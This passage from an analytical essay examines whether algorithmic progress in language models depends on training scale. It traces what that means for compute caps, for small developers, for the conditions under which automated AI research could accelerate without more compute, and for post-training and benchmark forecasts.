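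Over five years, a doubling every 8 months would make the permitted compute worth about 180 times as much, while a doubling every 13 months would make it worth about 25 times as much. Future progress may be slower than even the 13-month rate, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the single switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which can't happen again.

But progress at a fixed scale has continued since that switch. The joint gain of 1.57-fold a year in the experiment on data and recipes needed no growth in compute, and it would compound to nearly tenfold over five years. A cap would therefore still become less effective over time, but more slowly than the usual threefold rate implies. A new architecture with a steeper curve would also help under a cap, but only by its multiplier at the permitted scale.

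Tillman also considers the opposite policy, in which governments let compute grow but try to hold back algorithms. In one published scenario, training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. He expects the policy to fail because a method whose advantage grows with scale becomes harder to overlook as compute increases. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's compute levels, so researchers who had missed it in 2017 would have found it since. This argument is plausible for inventions as large as the Transformer, but weaker for changes like the boundary operator or model growth, where the reported improvement in the exponent is a few per cent and a tuning error can hide it.

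### Small developers

Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown can also be used to roughly estimate the disadvantage of small developers. For models trained with 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a total gain from algorithms of perhaps 20-fold over a decade, while hardware would have improved 32-fold by Moore's law. At the largest compute budgets, algorithms improved far more than hardware did.

A higher exponent also widens the relative gap between developers who use the same method. A developer with a ten-thousandth of a rival's compute has 1.9 times the rival's reducible loss with the LSTM's exponent, and 2.4 times with the Transformer's. Publishing the Transformer helped both developers, but the larger one more.

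*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that models with small budgets can catch up with the frontier in the long run. In its model, algorithms that raise the exponent would not change this result, because they have the same effect as multiplying one of the existing growth rates by some factor. The relative gap can still widen for years. Once both developers approach the same loss floor, the difference in nats shrinks whatever the exponent is. However, the result does not establish how soon this happens, and small differences in loss near the floor may still matter.

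Scale dependence also affects who makes discoveries, because small tests can miss methods that help only in large models. In the Epoch AI review, Ho cites a researcher from the team that trained GPT-4.5 who said many ideas had the opposite problem, looking good at small scale but failing at large scale. Testing at several scales helps with both problems, and large developers can do that more easily.

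### Automated research without more compute

If AI systems take over AI research, better systems could find better algorithms, which would produce still better systems. The largest disagreement is about whether this loop could accelerate with no growth in training compute, an outcome many researchers call a software intelligence explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out a condition for it. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The loop accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

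1. the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs;
2. the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index;
3. the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7.

They put the first quantity at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. To estimate it, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's February 2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff reported that an AI system had made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect per point to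 be rising.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, so it also depends on how the dispute about scale is resolved. The table below changes only that rate and keeps the other original values.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Return to research | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Forethought, compute held at 10^18 FLOP | 0.58 | 26% |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.0 | 15% |
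| 10-fold | Epoch AI, all training | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold rate, the estimate of 9% would already be above the threshold. But research inputs have probably also grown faster recently, so this is not good evidence that the loop has started to accelerate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation can't establish whether the loop has started to accelerate while estimates of past progress differ this much.

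Ho makes the argument for the first row in general terms. Models of an intelligence explosion assume that software progress comes from research effort, or from research effort and the compute used for experiments. If much of that progress came from scaling up training runs, those models overstate what research alone can achieve. Ho thinks this makes an explosion less likely but not impossible. He gives about a 15% chance of software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in one year.

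Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the bottleneck with two formulas. In the usual one, capability is A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so a better algorithm always helps. In the extreme alternative, capability is

min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Once A exceeds T, further improvements to the algorithms do nothing until compute grows. If T stays fixed, capability stops at T², however many automated researchers are at work.

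They overstate the evidence when they say that Gundlach and colleagues have shown conclusively that the first formula is wrong. That result depends on an LSTM slope measured over about a tenfold range of compute. The second formula is a limiting case, and nobody has fitted it to data.

One of several replies to the bottleneck argument is that past researchers had little reason to look for methods suited to fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have developed algorithms that favour large scales because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for other methods, and the historical record would be a poor guide to what they would find.

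Ho's replies include new methods that scale much better than the Transformer, a large number of constant gains, and better data. He thinks the first two are probably hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found more of them already. Better data is the more serious possibility. The gain of 12.0 from better text came at a small, fixed amount of compute, and automated researchers could test many ways of selecting or writing text with little compute. But researchers can't keep filtering the same web pages indefinitely, and the experiment did not include synthetic data.

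Tillman argues that scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes new algorithms worth using, many more may be available at 10^32 FLOP than at 10^27, and an explosion that began after a long build-up of compute could use them all. If so, the past rate of algorithmic progress at fixed compute is a poor guide to the future rate, which supports wider uncertainty more than it supports either side.

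A separate bottleneck is the compute that researchers need to test their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do. Scale-dependent methods would make experiments more likely to need this extra compute, because a small experiment can't reveal an advantage that appears only in large models. On both bottlenecks, the evidence on scaling exponents therefore favours a slower loop without ruling out a fast one.

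### Post-training and benchmark scores

A loss exponent describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from later stages, especially reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models need far more compute to answer a question. Ho's review lists gains of 5-fold to 30-fold for many individual post-training methods.

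None of these gains would appear in a curve of pretraining loss. They may well depend on scale, since reinforcement learning needs a model that already solves some of the problems it attempts. Tillman considers this likely but knows of no clean measurement of how the multiplier changes with compute. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so outsiders can't estimate a trend.

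Benchmark scores add another step between loss and a forecast. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which makes the relation useful for projections. But this is a correlation across models that also differ in data, post-training and architecture. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, so a rising score may overstate improvement on other tasks.

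A forecaster who had known the exponent of pretraining loss exactly, and had correctly predicted the growth in training compute, would still have expected much less recent AI progress than there was. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At 6.5 points for each factor of e in training compute, a developer using unchanged methods would need about 12 times the compute to gain that much. But Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms.
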